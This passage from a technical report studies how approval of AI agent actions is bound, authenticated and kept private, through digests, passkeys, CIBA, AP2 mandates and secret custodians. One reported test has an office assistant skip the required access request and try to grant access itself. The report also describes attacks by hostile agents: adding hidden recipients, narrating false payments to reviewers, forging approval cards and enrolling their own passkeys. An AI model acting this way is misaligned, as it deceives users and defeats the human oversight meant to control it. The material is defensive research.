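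### Microsoft's action-bound approval design

In June 2026, Microsoft accepted its own digest-bound design, architecture decision record (ADR) 0030. An ADR is a document that explains a design choice. The design is part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project that Microsoft's *Securing MCP* presents as a way to enforce policy around tool calls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no built-in policy check before a call runs.

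According to Kodathala and colleagues, ADR 0030 computes a digest over the whole action, allows one use per approval and refuses the action if validation fails. A language model's answer can't satisfy a step reserved for a person. When they tested the toolkit's code, changed arguments failed the digest check and an extra recipient changed the digest. They called it the strongest outside design they tested. It differs from their gateway mainly in how much it leaves to the program that uses it:

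| Feature | ADR 0030 | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the complete action | Yes | Yes |
| One execution per approval | Yes | Yes |
| Card drawn from the call | Left to the surrounding program | Yes |
| Limits on pending requests | Left to the surrounding program | Yes |
| Signature from the approver's device over the action | No | Yes |

The toolkit also shows why the fixed format matters. According to its documentation, it writes decimal numbers in Python's style instead of following RFC 8785. For three of five sample numbers, a checker written in another programming language would compute a different digest. The mismatch causes a refusal, so it can block a legitimate action but doesn't let a changed one through.

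Deployed agent software is less consistent. Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms, of which three passed, one partly passed and four failed.

A digest check also has to cover every route to execution. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from an open-source project for managing websites, describes a case where one approval interface used a digest to detect outdated reviews while another interface to the same function supplied none. A mediator avoids this if it checks the digest immediately before execution, where all routes meet. The browser card that Irshad and colleagues designed has such a check when a form leaves the browser.

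### Files that the digest doesn't cover

The digest protects only what the descriptor contains. In the email example, the body argument holds the full text of the report. If the call named `report.txt` as an attachment instead, someone could replace the file's contents after approval without changing the path or the digest. The mediator can prevent this by including the file's own digest in the descriptor, or by storing a copy of the file and sending that copy.

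Commands are harder because the files they read can refer to other files. In Hossen's example, `deploy.yml` lists the steps for deploying a project. One step runs Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources from configuration files. One of these files loads another directory, which sets the access rights. If someone edits that directory after the approval to let the deployed software write to a storage area, `deploy.yml` keeps the same digest, but the deployment grants a permission that the reviewer never approved.

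Hossen tested this kind of change on local copies of public projects. In one, the reviewer approves a policy file, but the thresholds are in a separate file. Editing one line of the second file lowered the number of people who must approve a high-risk change from one to zero, and a check on the approved file still passed.

Hossen's remedy is to bind the approval to the authority set, which contains every file in the project that the task is configured to read. Let R be the current state of the project's files, t the task, and A(R, t) its authority set. If the approval binds a set of files S, it is sound when

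S ⊇ A(R, t)

and exact when

S = A(R, t).

An approval is sound if it covers everything the task reads, and exact if it also covers nothing else, so that unrelated edits don't invalidate it. To compute one digest for the set, the mediator sorts the file paths, pairs each path with its file's digest, and hashes the whole list. If a tool loads every file in a directory, the approval must also cover the list of files there. Otherwise, someone could add a file without changing any of the existing digests.

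Hossen then measured how often the difference matters, using 5,251 commits from 20 public repositories. A repository holds a project's files and their history, and a commit is a saved version of them. Of these commits, 542 changed a file in the authority set, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file as it was. The following table shows what would happen to a standing approval under four kinds of binding:

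| The approval binds | Commits that would require a new approval | Authority-set changes that would pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text of a command | 0 | 542 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| The authority set | 542 | 0 |
| The whole commit | 5,251 | 0 |

These were ordinary edits with no attacker involved, so most of the 296 were presumably harmless. They show how often a reviewer's approval would have carried over to files the reviewer had never seen in their current form.

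Hossen chose projects in which the approved file leads to others, and one project accounts for 130 of the 296 commits, so 54.6% isn't an estimate for software projects in general. Without that project, the share is 43.6%. The 95% interval for the full figure, which allows for differences between projects, runs from 35.6% to 70.6%. Even at 35.6%, checking one file would not be enough to protect a standing approval.

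Binding an approval to the whole commit is the simplest choice for a single deployment, because the system can run exactly the version that the reviewer approved. It works badly for standing approvals, because correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation would end them. Binding the approval to the authority set is a compromise that requires a new request on about one commit in ten.

### Who decides which files count

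An authority set is only useful if someone can list it correctly, which takes work. Hossen's own audit of 30 candidate sets, compiled by a script and by hand, left eight unchanged, corrected 12 and excluded ten, seven of them because they couldn't be completed.

A coding agent can draw on what it has already read of the project to produce an approval record, but the record may cover too many files. In June 2026, Hossen asked Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce approval records for four tasks. Of the 62 records that could cover several files, 61 had a correctly computed digest and 59 covered every file in the audited set. Only 24 matched the set exactly, and most of the others included extra files.

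One of the three failures was less serious because a checker would have rejected the record, whose digest used the wrong format. The other two were valid records for a Terraform deployment but covered none of its Terraform files, so a checker that relied on them would have accepted any change to the cloud configuration. Both came from Claude Code, which produced four different sets in eight attempts at the same task, while Codex CLI produced the audited set all eight times.

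Asking the agents to report when one file wasn't enough didn't help either. They raised the warning in 44 of 48 runs where the task depended on several files, but also in 15 of 16 runs where one file was enough. Newer models, or the same ones with more time to reason (Codex CLI ran with reasoning turned off), might do better. But a hostile agent could still leave out the file it planned to change, so the list would still need checking.

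Hossen recommends that the approval gate compute the digest itself and get the list of files from a source it can verify. There are three options:

- The tool can record its own inputs. Terraform, for example, can save a plan that contains the configuration and later carry out that plan.
- The project can declare the files in a manifest, a list that the approval also covers and that people review like any other file.
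- The gate can include whole directories. This is easy to check but leads to more requests, and it can miss a file elsewhere. In two of the three tasks that depended on several files, one audited file was outside the main directories.

The gate can then treat the agent's list as a suggestion and compare it with one of these sources. The system also has to run the task from the files it has just verified, because otherwise someone could edit them between the check and the run.

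### Conditions outside the project

The authority set covers only files in the repository, and Hossen leaves downloaded packages, cloud resources and secrets to other controls. In the earlier `cargo build` example, the malicious code was in an outside package, so a digest of the programmer's own files wouldn't necessarily cover it. A lockfile, which lists the exact version and digest of each package, would keep the package from changing after approval, but it wouldn't help if the package was already malicious when the programmer approved the build.

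Other conditions can't be fixed in advance. The mailing list in the earlier example may gain members, or another payment may use up the budget. Saha (2026), in *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, proposes separating an agent's general permissions from the decision about whether a particular action may run now, based on the current budget, existing reservations, the status of the approval and whether someone has activated an emergency stop. *DAS Execution Finality* (IETF, 2026) describes a component that reconstructs the pending operation just before it takes effect and runs it only if every required condition still holds. Both are individual drafts, not adopted IETF standards.

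Someone still has to choose the required conditions. If the mediator required that nothing had changed, almost no action would run, because a mailbox or an account can change every minute. A practical rule is to record the facts that mattered to the reviewer. For the mailing list, the descriptor could include the members' addresses, so that a new member would require a new approval but an unrelated message in the same mailbox would not.

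A short gap remains between the mediator's final check and the moment the action takes effect. Only the service that controls the data can close this gap, by checking the condition and making the change in one step. For example, a file server could accept a request to delete a folder only if the folder hasn't changed since the reviewer saw it. If the service doesn't support conditional requests like this, the mediator can only shorten the gap.

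### What the formal proof establishes

Tests can show that particular attacks fail, but they can't cover every order in which an attacker might send messages. So Kodathala and colleagues modelled their gateway in Tamarin, a program that proves statements about security protocols or finds attacks that refute them. They assumed that the agent is as hostile as in their threat model but can't forge a signature or find two descriptors with the same digest. The proof applies to any number of sessions.

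The main result concerns binding. If the descriptor Δ runs under the approval identifier *id* at time t, then the user must have approved that descriptor under that identifier earlier:

Execute(Δ, *id*) at t ⟹ Approve(Δ, *id*) at some t′ < t.

The single-use result says that two executions under the same identifier must be the same event:

Execute(*id*) at t₁ and Execute(*id*) at t₂ ⟹ t₁ = t₂.

The second result needs no assumption about the user or the device. Binding needs three, and the researchers removed them one at a time to see what would happen. Tamarin found an attack in each case:

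| Assumption | Attack if it is false | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer decides from the card's trusted fields | The agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as a payment of 5 to Alice, and the user believes it | The user's device signed the digest of the real payment |
| Only the holder of the device can enrol the user's first passkey | The agent enrols its own passkey for a user who has none and approves its own calls | Each approval permits at most one execution |
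| The approval page displays the action that the device signs | The page shows one request and gets the device to sign another | The action that runs is the one the device signed |

The researchers also used Tamarin to examine weaker designs. An approval for a whole session passed the single-use test but failed both binding tests. When they removed the step that marks an approval as used, only the single-use property failed. Binding and single use therefore need separate mechanisms. In all, the analysis covered 53 statements, including attacks it was expected to find, and every result matched the researchers' predictions.

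The proof covers a model of the gateway, not the actual code, which is about 5,600 lines of Python. The model assumes, for example, that two different descriptors never produce the same card, which the researchers tested in the code but did not prove. It leaves out expiry times and the free text that a standing grant can allow. It also represents an action by properties such as its tool, target and amount, so it does not cover changes to a file that a command reads later.

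The gateway can enforce the second assumption by requiring a one-time code to enrol the first passkey and sending that code through a channel the agent can't use. For the third, it can send the approval page directly to the user's phone and reject the agent's credentials there. The user still has to trust the page, because a passkey device doesn't display the data it signs. The first assumption depends on the reviewer, so the gateway can only help by making the trusted fields more prominent than the agent's explanation.

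## Proving that the request is genuine and that a person approved it

A digest ties an approval to one action, but it doesn't show who gave the approval. If the agent in the weekly-report example could press the approve button, its blind copy would pass every digest check. A request on the reviewer's screen may also come from the agent instead of the mediator. An approval channel therefore has to authenticate both the request and the answer.

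A forged approval request does the most harm when the agent can reuse the user's response. Clicking a fake button approves nothing, but if the user types a password or code into a fake approval card, the agent can enter it on the real one.

### How the reviewer can recognise a genuine request

Ctrl-Alt-Del in Windows NT is a secure attention key, a key combination that the operating system itself responds to. Linux has similar combinations. A mediator built into the operating system could use such a key to open its list of pending approvals. This relies on habit, and a user who forgets to press the keys may believe a forged approval card.

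A protected system dialog needs no special key. By default, Windows dims the screen and shows its request for administrator rights on a separate "secure desktop", where programs with ordinary rights can't draw over the dialog or click its buttons. But an agent with administrator rights could turn this protection off.

A browser can reserve part of its window in the same way. The card that Irshad and colleagues designed appears in the browser's own frame, where web pages can't draw. This is enough for an agent that acts only inside web pages. But an agent that controls the mouse and keyboard of the whole computer can click a button in the frame, so the mediator must also reject simulated clicks.

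With a second device, usually a phone, the request doesn't pass through the agent's computer at all.

| Where the request appears | Why the agent can't forge it | What this assumes about the agent's computer |
|---|---|---|
| A screen opened by a secure attention key | Only the operating system responds to the key | The core of the operating system is intact |
| A protected system dialog | Ordinary programs can't draw over it or click it | The system is intact and the agent has no administrator rights |
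| The browser's own frame | Web pages can't draw there | The browser and the system are intact, and the agent acts only inside pages |
| The user's phone | The mediator sends the card straight to the phone | Nothing, provided that the agent can't control the phone from the computer |

The condition in the last row is easy to overlook, since some laptops can mirror a phone's screen and pass clicks to it. Users should also open the approval page from an app or a saved address, because a link in the agent's chat could lead to a fake one.

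### Answers that the agent could give itself

The mediator needs an answer that the agent can't read and reuse, produce itself, or relay to another action. A "yes" in the agent's chat meets none of these requirements. Besides the impersonations described earlier, Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which two agents rightly distrusted an email that claimed to come from their owner. The agents then asked whoever was using the owner's Discord account to confirm their identity, though that account might itself have been compromised.

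The user's phone computes a one-time code from a secret it shares with the service. If that secret is also on the agent's computer, for example in a password manager that the agent can open, the agent can compute valid codes itself. Even if the agent can't get the secret, a user who types a code into the chat gives the agent a code it can use to approve any action. In the simulation with false narration, 54% of attacks succeeded when the user approved with a code, the same rate as with a card written by the agent.

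A push notification is better because the answer goes directly from the phone to the service. The agent never sees the answer, but it can keep triggering prompts until the user gives in. A notification that reads only "Approve this request?" also doesn't describe the action. One that opened the mediator's card would give much of the protection of a passkey. However, the service would store only a note that the user had approved, which an outsider would have to trust.

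| Answer | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent produce it? | Can the agent use it for another action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the chat | Yes | Yes, or an accomplice can | Yes |
| One-time code typed into the chat | Yes | Only with access to the secret | Yes |
| Push notification | No | Only with control of the phone | No, if the service ties the tap to one stored action |
| Passkey signature | Possibly, but this doesn't help it | Only with control of the device or a key of its own | No, if the signature covers the action |

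Many developers' tools give the agent even more access when they ask for approval, because a typical kit for building agents runs the approval function in the same process as the agent. Kodathala and colleagues count this as a failure by design, since anyone who takes over that process can answer the approval request. They didn't test this experimentally. Developers can avoid the problem by running the approval step as a separate service.

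### What a passkey signs

A passkey consists of two keys. The user's device keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and the mediator stores the public key, which can only check them. In the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, an approval works as follows:

1. The mediator takes the digest h of the stored call, gives the request an identifier *id*, and chooses a nonce n, which is a random value that it uses only once.
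2. It combines them into a challenge, c = SHA-256(JCS({*tag*, h, *id*, n, g})). Here, *tag* states the purpose of the signature, and g is the digest of a standing grant if the user has chosen one. JCS is the fixed text format that the mediator also uses for the digest.
3. It sends the card and the challenge to the approval page on the user's phone. The agent receives only the identifier.
4. The user reads the card and passes a fingerprint, face or PIN check. The device then produces the signature s = Sign(*sk*, A ‖ SHA-256(C)), where *sk* is the private key and ‖ joins two pieces of data. A is a record from the device, which includes whether the user passed the check. C contains the challenge and the address of the website.
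5. The mediator verifies the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge, the website and the user check are as expected.

Each part of the challenge prevents a different misuse. The digest ties the signature to this email, so the agent can't use it for an email with a blind copy. The identifier ties the signature to one request, so sending the same email twice takes two approvals. The nonce keeps an old signature from satisfying a new challenge.

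The named fields also keep different requests from producing the same signed text. If the mediator joined the values without names, identifier 12 with nonce 3 would give "123", and so would identifier 1 with nonce 23. A signature for one request could then count for the other.

A passkey signs only for the website address where the user registered it, so a fake approval page at another address can't obtain a signature that the mediator will accept. A one-time code doesn't have this protection, because the user can type it into a fake page.

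The device doesn't display the email, though. The fingerprint prompt usually names the website, and the challenge is only a string of random-looking characters, so the user depends on the approval page to show the right request. A signing device with its own trusted screen, like those many banks issue, would remove that dependence.

### Whether the second device makes a difference

Kodathala and colleagues compared the phone design with a simpler one, in which trusted code showed the same card on the agent's own computer and the user confirmed it there without a signature. The two designs gave the same result in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated reviewer. The other three combinations differed because only the phone version offered standing grants, so the second device itself added no measurable benefit.

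The design of the experiments guaranteed this result, because the simulated attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's display. The card on the laptop was therefore always as trustworthy as the card on the phone. The experiments show that a trusted card on the computer is enough against an agent that can't alter it, but they can't show what a phone adds when the display is compromised.

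Kodathala and colleagues give two remaining reasons for using a phone. It keeps the decision out of reach of malicious code on the agent's computer, and the phone's signature lets an outsider verify the approval. Only the first requires a second device, because many laptops also have signing hardware. But a signature made on a compromised laptop may cover a different action from the one shown on the screen.

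The case for a phone therefore depends on what the agent can do. It is strong for a coding agent that runs commands on the user's laptop, but much weaker for a shopping agent that runs on a company's server and never touches the computer where the user reads the card. A phone might also make people read more carefully, or less carefully because of the smaller screen, but Kodathala and colleagues didn't run tests with people.

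Moving the card to a phone can also achieve less than it appears to, because many passkeys synchronise between a person's devices. A passkey created on the phone may end up on the laptop too. A mediator that relies on the phone being separate should require a passkey that stays on one device.

### Enrolling the device

A signature shows that the holder of a certain key approved the action. It is evidence about the user only if the mediator knows whose key it is. Otherwise the agent could enrol a passkey of its own, as in the attack found with Tamarin.

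The gateway's one-time enrolment code prevents this only if the agent can't read the code on its way to the user. That rules out email, the usual choice, for the many agents whose tasks include reading the user's email. A company could instead give the user the code in person, or enrol the device before connecting the agent to anything.

If a user who loses a phone can register a new one by clicking a link in an email, the system is only as secure as the user's mailbox. A safer mediator would require an existing passkey or an identity check by a person before registering the new phone, and would stop accepting the lost phone's key.

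### Identity and authority

Even a correctly identified person may have no right to approve an action. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Although nobody had attacked the agent, it skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly.

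The article then follows a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks the assistant for permission to view a dashboard. Emily can confirm that she wants to submit the request, but only a designated approver can grant it. Before the change takes effect, a separate service checks that Emily still qualifies for access and that the approver can still grant it. The service takes the details from the stored request rather than from the agent's output. If Emily urges the agent to grant the access itself, the application rejects the attempt because the agent's account can't change permissions.

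According to a Biometric Update article, a signed-in session is enough for routine requests, but riskier ones should require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey or a biometric check. The article offers one practitioner's design advice and no measurements, but the principle of separating the person who asks from the person who decides applies to any organisation.

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar separation between users and the organisation that deploys the agent. A user may request something that the organisation's policy forbids, and the organisation may give the agent tools that a particular user isn't allowed to use. The mediator therefore needs a list of who may approve what, and has to check it again just before the action runs. In Emily's case, for example, the approver could have changed jobs in the meantime.

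Some actions justify two approvers. For a large payment, the mediator can show the card to two people and wait until both have signed a challenge with the same digest. It must verify that the signatures come from different people, since one person may own two devices, and that neither of them requested the payment. The required number of approvers must also be something the agent can't change, unlike the thresholds in Hossen's example.

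If two approvers each wrongly accept one harmful request in five and their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same harmful request only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). In practice, adding the second approver probably helps less than this. Both people read the same card, so neither can see a recipient that it omits. The second person may also rely on the first person's decision. The mediator can reduce this by hiding that decision until the second person has answered.

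### Approval through a login service

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter et al., 2021), usually shortened to CIBA, specifies a standard way to ask for consent on a separate device, so organisations don't have to build all of this themselves. An ordinary web login sends the user's browser to a login page. With CIBA, the requesting program contacts the login service directly, and the service asks the user on a phone. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes the standard, gives the example of a customer who authorises a payment at a shop or fuel station.

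CIBA establishes who consented but does not by itself describe an agent's action in detail. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), a standard from 2023, add a structured description. Instead of asking for a general permission to send email, a program can ask to send one email to two named addresses. For the weekly report, the combination could work like this:

1. The mediator sends the login service the user's identifier and the details of the email, including both recipients.
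2. The login service shows the details on the user's phone.
3. The user logs in there and approves or refuses.
4. If the user approves, the service gives the mediator an access token for that email.
5. The mail server compares the email with the details behind the token before sending it.

The details are only as reliable as the program that supplies them, so if the agent fills them in, the user is again approving the agent's own description. CIBA also has a short text field, the binding message, that appears on the phone. A profile from ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity network, requires this field to contain a readable statement of purpose. A discussion among the standard's developers, OpenID Foundation's *binding_message uses possibly undefined "plain text" term*, favoured short text with a limited set of characters. This would make it harder to hide or reorder words, but the message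 could still be false.

Kodathala and colleagues point out that the user signs nothing in this process. The login service issues a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, so the mediator must keep it away from the agent. In a dispute, the evidence is the login service's own record. That may be enough within one company, but it is weaker evidence between a customer and a merchant who don't trust the same service.

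### Signed mandates for payments

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 for purchases that involve several parties. It records the user's consent in mandates, which are signed statements of what the user has authorized. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the user agreed to the purchase, and a payment mandate authorizes the payment.

The consent takes place on a trusted surface, which AP2 defines as a "secure, non-agentic interface" that displays the contents of the mandates. When the user is present, the purchase of a pair of headphones goes through these steps, as Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe them for version 0.2:

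1. The shopping agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the final checkout, which includes the price.
2. The agent selects a payment method from the user's credential provider, such as a digital wallet.
3. The agent sends the contents of both mandates to the trusted surface, which displays them and asks for consent.
4. After the user agrees, the system signs both mandates. Each contains the same digest of the merchant's signed checkout.
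5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token limited to this purchase.
6. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the checkout it originally signed, and its payment processor completes the payment.

The shared digest prevents the agent from applying a payment mandate for the headphones to a different cart. The merchant's signature helps authenticate the request. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related standard for checkout data, requires the shopping platform to verify this signature before showing the user the checkout. This prevents the agent from changing the price before the user sees it.

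The signature on a mandate doesn't always come from the user's device. The signing key may belong to the user's payment credential, or a trusted company that provides the agent may hold it. In the second case, the merchant learns that the company vouches for the user's consent, and has to rely on the company's trusted surface and key storage.

Version 0.2, from April 2026, also covers purchases made while the user is away. The user approves an open mandate that sets limits, such as a maximum price and a list of merchants, and specifies the agent's public key. The agent later signs a closed mandate for a specific cart, and the merchant and the credential provider check that it stays within the limits. The agent can produce this signature by design, so an open mandate works like a standing grant, and only its limits protect the user.

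### What the formal analysis of AP2 found

In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined AP2 and three other protocols with Tamarin, the program Kodathala and colleagues used to analyse their gateway. For each question, they modelled what the published documents permit and used Tamarin to search for a sequence of steps that broke a security rule. They then looked for a small change that removed the problem and still allowed normal payments.

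They examined 86 cases across the four protocols and counted 40 new problems, ten of them in AP2. Another seven AP2 cases covered issues that were already known or served to calibrate the method. They confirmed two of the new AP2 problems in its published software:

- One checking function can accept a payment mandate without confirming that it belongs to the final checkout. This happens if the program that calls the function doesn't supply the expected digest. If it does, the function rejects a mismatch.
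- When merchants' identifiers are empty, the software compares their names and websites instead. A different merchant with the same name and website can then pass as one the user allowed.

Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2 matches merchants by identifier, so a misleading name can't redirect a payment when the identifiers are present. The merchant problem arises when they are missing, which is the case Jiang and colleagues tested. Requiring a non-empty, authenticated identifier would fix it.

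These findings don't show that anyone can steal money from a working AP2 service. Jiang and colleagues state that they counted inconsistencies in the analysed documents and code, and that other parts of a payment system may catch them. Tamarin also can't confirm that a model matches the written specification, so people have to judge that. The results are most useful to developers, because they identify checks that the protocol leaves to whoever writes the surrounding program.

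A larger limit would remain even if no checks were missing. AP2's *Core Concepts* says the protocol anchors trust in "non-repudiable proof of intent from the user", but the mandates protect data only after someone has signed it, and most of the shopping happens before then. Suppose false product information leads the agent to choose a worse pair of headphones at a higher price. The trusted surface shows that pair and price accurately, the user agrees, and every signature is valid.

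Aviv and colleagues include this kind of manipulation among the 48 threats they identify in version 0.2. They rate eight of the 48 as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they demonstrated attacks covering all eight on their own test system. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which studies an early version, also concludes that correct signatures don't make the information behind a mandate trustworthy.

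Aviv and colleagues also describe purchases where the mandate names an online marketplace but a hidden seller supplies the goods. The user has correctly authenticated the marketplace but still doesn't know who is selling the headphones.

### What a receipt proves

A receipt is a signed record of an approval that an outsider can verify. In the gateway, anyone with the user's public key and the website's identifier can check a receipt without contacting the mediator. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent kits and programs and judged that none produces such a record. Most store only an unsigned note that someone approved.

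A note protected by a secret key that two parties share is better than an unsigned one, but either party could have created it. With a passkey, only the user's device holds the private key. This supports non-repudiation, which means that the signer can't credibly deny having made the signature. Kodathala and colleagues proved the following statement for their model, assuming that only the user could enrol the first passkey:

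an outsider accepts (h, *id*, g) ⟹ the user's device signed exactly (h, *id*, g).

The statement concerns the device, and people often want a receipt to prove more than that:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The private key signed this digest | The signature |
| The key belongs to the named user | The enrolment record |
| The user unlocked the device | The device's record of the check, if nobody else knows the PIN |
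| The user had authority to approve | The organisation's list of approvers at that time |
| The page showed the user this action | Trust in the page that displayed the card |
| The user read and understood the card | Nothing in the receipt |
| The action ran | The executor's log |

The last few rows matter most in a dispute. If a faulty approval page did not show the weekly report's blind-copy recipient, the receipt would still pass verification. An organisation that treated the receipt as proof of consent would then blame the user for a fault in its own software.

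The records around the receipt can help to settle such a dispute. UCP notes that a mandate needs a fixed text format because it passes through several systems and people may verify it months after the purchase. A digest is useless to an investigator without the descriptor behind it, so the mediator should keep the descriptor and record which version of the display code drew the card. An investigator can then redraw the card and see whether the second address was on it.

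## Protecting private information in the approval channel

The mediator has to keep everything an approval card showed in order to redraw it months later. For the weekly report, that includes both addresses and the full text. Other requests contain account numbers, passwords or details about people who have never used the agent. Reviewing an action therefore creates copies of private data that more people and systems can read than the user may expect.

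| Reader | What it may see by accident | What it should get |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Passwords typed into the chat, reviewers' comments | The outcome of the request |
| The company that runs the model | Everything in the agent's context | Only what the task requires |
| A tool | Credentials for other services | Its own arguments |
| Colleagues who share an approval queue | The text of each other's emails | Requests they are allowed to decide |
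| The phone's notification service | Recipients and subject lines | The fact that a request is waiting |
| People with access to the logs | All of this, months later | What they need to settle a dispute |

The agent wrote the call, so it already knows the recipients and the text of the report. The main things to keep from the agent are secrets it doesn't need to read, such as passwords and payment details.

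### Giving a password to a tool but not to the agent

Suppose the weekly report needs sales figures, and the tool that fetches them needs the user's key to the sales database. If the user pastes the key into the chat, it enters the agent's context and goes to the model provider. An instruction planted in a later email could then get the agent to send the key to a stranger.

The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) offers a way around the agent. Elicitation, the feature through which a tool's server asks the user a question, has two modes. In form mode, the answer passes through the client, which is the program that connects the agent to the server. URL mode sends the user to a web page instead, and servers must use it for passwords, access keys and payment credentials. The request for the database key works like this:

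1. The server sends the client a web address and a message explaining why it needs the key.
2. The client shows the full address and asks the user for permission to open it.
3. The user opens the page and types the key there.
4. The server stores the key under the user's identity.
5. The client repeats the original request, and the server uses the stored key to fetch the figures.

The client must open the page so that neither the client nor the model can read it. On an iPhone, for example, the specification accepts Apple's separate Safari view but not an embedded view that the app can inspect. The server must keep personal data out of the web address, because the client can see the address. The address also must not log in whoever opens it.

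An "accept" in URL mode means only that the user agreed to open the page, so a mediator shouldn't treat it as approval of a payment. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the message that told the client when the user had finished, so the client now finds out by repeating the request.

The server has to check who opens the page. Otherwise one user, Alice, could request a link and trick another user, Bob, into opening it. Bob would think he was connecting his own account, but the server would store his access under Alice's identity.

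The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, has similar rules. It also forbids agents from falling back to form mode if the client doesn't support URL mode. The agent has to find another safe method or let the operation fail.

URL mode has two limits. The specification defines sensitive information as secrets that grant access or authorize transactions, so a server may still use a form to ask for a home address. And an agent that can take screenshots of the user's whole screen could still read the page, so in that case the user should open it on a phone.

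### What a browser agent sees during a takeover

A browser agent needs a different solution because it works on the same login page as the user. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes a takeover mode in which the agent pauses at a login and the user takes control of its virtual browser.

| Stage | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| Before the takeover | Screenshots of the pages it visits, including the login page |
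| During the takeover | No screenshots |
| After the takeover | Screenshots again, usually of a page where the user is logged in |

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent* quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT doesn't collect or store data entered in this mode. Users can't verify this themselves, because they type into a browser that OpenAI provides.

The user also has to be careful about when to return control, because the agent's next screenshot could include a card number still visible in a payment form. Cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, persist across sessions until the user signs out or deletes them. They let the agent act in the account without learning the password, possibly long after the task the user logged in for. A purchase in that account should therefore still need its own approval.

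### Letting a custodian use the secret

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of giving agents access as "authorization by exposure", in which the system lets an agent do something once by giving it a secret that works many times. The paper cites an audit of 17,022 agent skills (add-on packages for agents) that found exploitable credential leaks in 520.

Their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) gives the secret to a custodian, trusted software that uses it on the agent's behalf. The mediator can take this role. Sending the weekly report would involve the following steps:

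1. The agent makes its normal call to the mail service, but with a reference such as "mail account" in place of the password. The reference gives the agent no access by itself.
2. The custodian converts the call into a standard description, o, and sends it to the user's device with a random value, r, that works only once.
3. The user reviews the description and approves it with a passkey, whose signature covers r and the digest of o, much as in the gateway. The same passkey check also produces an unlocking key, W.
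4. The device sends the signature and W to the custodian over an encrypted connection.
5. The custodian verifies the signature, unlocks the password, sends the email and returns the result to the agent.

The custodian stores its secrets M only as the ciphertext C = Enc_K(M), and the key K only as Wrap_W(K), which W can unlock. Someone who copies the custodian's storage therefore can't read the secrets without the user's device. A standing grant weakens this protection because the custodian must keep W until the grant ends, and anyone who can read its memory during that time can read the secrets.

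In a test on a single machine, a call through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The test used a simulated signing device and excluded the user's reading time. Yu and colleagues prove by hand that the protocol has six of their seven security properties. The seventh, protection against someone who reads the custodian's memory while it is working, requires special hardware. They leave a computer-checked proof to future work.

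The result returned to the agent can also contain a secret. For example, if the agent asks a service to create a new access key, the response will include the key. The approval therefore has to limit both what the custodian does and what it returns.

Yu and colleagues treat the action's description as non-sensitive, so they don't require the custodian to encrypt it when sending it to the user's device. That is reasonable for many technical operations but not for email, because the recipient list alone can reveal that someone is consulting a lawyer or looking for a new job. A mediator that handles email should encrypt the description too.

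### What the agent, the notification and the card can reveal

The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built gives the agent only an opaque identifier and the outcome. This protects facts that the mediator adds to the card and the agent may not know. For example, a warning about a first-time recipient reveals something about the user's earlier contacts, and an expanded mailing list names its members.

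A reviewer's comments can leak information too. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* passes the reviewer's reason for a refusal to the agent, which helps the agent correct its mistake. But if the reviewer writes "Don't copy Sam, he's being dismissed on Friday", that sentence enters the agent's context and goes to the model provider. Having reviewers choose from a short list of standard reasons, such as "wrong recipient", would prevent most of these leaks.

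A phone notification passes through the phone maker's servers and may appear on a locked screen, so it should show only that a request is waiting. Tapping it should open the card.

The card should not load anything from external servers. Suppose the agent drafts an email with a linked image whose web address includes a customer's account number. If the card loads the image for a preview, it sends the account number to the image's server before the reviewer has made a decision. Showing the address as plain text avoids the leak and lets the reviewer notice the number. The Model Context Protocol similarly forbids clients from loading the page linked in a URL-mode request before the user agrees.

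### How much a third-party reviewer needs to see

These measures keep data from readers who don't need it, but a reviewer can't judge an action without some information about it. Suppose a company hires an outside firm to approve the emails its agents send at night. One of those emails is a weekly report that names customers who are behind on their payments, and the firm's staff have no right to know who those customers are.

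If the approval card for an emailed report shows only the main recipient, the reviewer won't see a blind copy to collector@example.test. If the card shows every recipient but hides the text, the reviewer can catch the blind copy but not a list of passwords that the agent has pasted into the report.

In the simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, a short card with only the payee and the amount let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full card. How often the simulated reviewer misses differences is an assumption, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

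They also tried the short card on the two simulated reviewers from their experiment with false narration:

| Simulated reviewer | Short card | Full card with the agent's explanation | Full card without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares everything on the card with the task | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Believes the agent's explanation | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The short card did much better than the full card with the reviewer who believes the agent, because it left out the agent's explanation. The explanation is therefore a good thing to remove when a card has to show less. Removing it can also protect privacy, since it may contain private details from the user's files. But removing the arguments as well raised the attack rate for this reviewer from 0.05 to 0.18.

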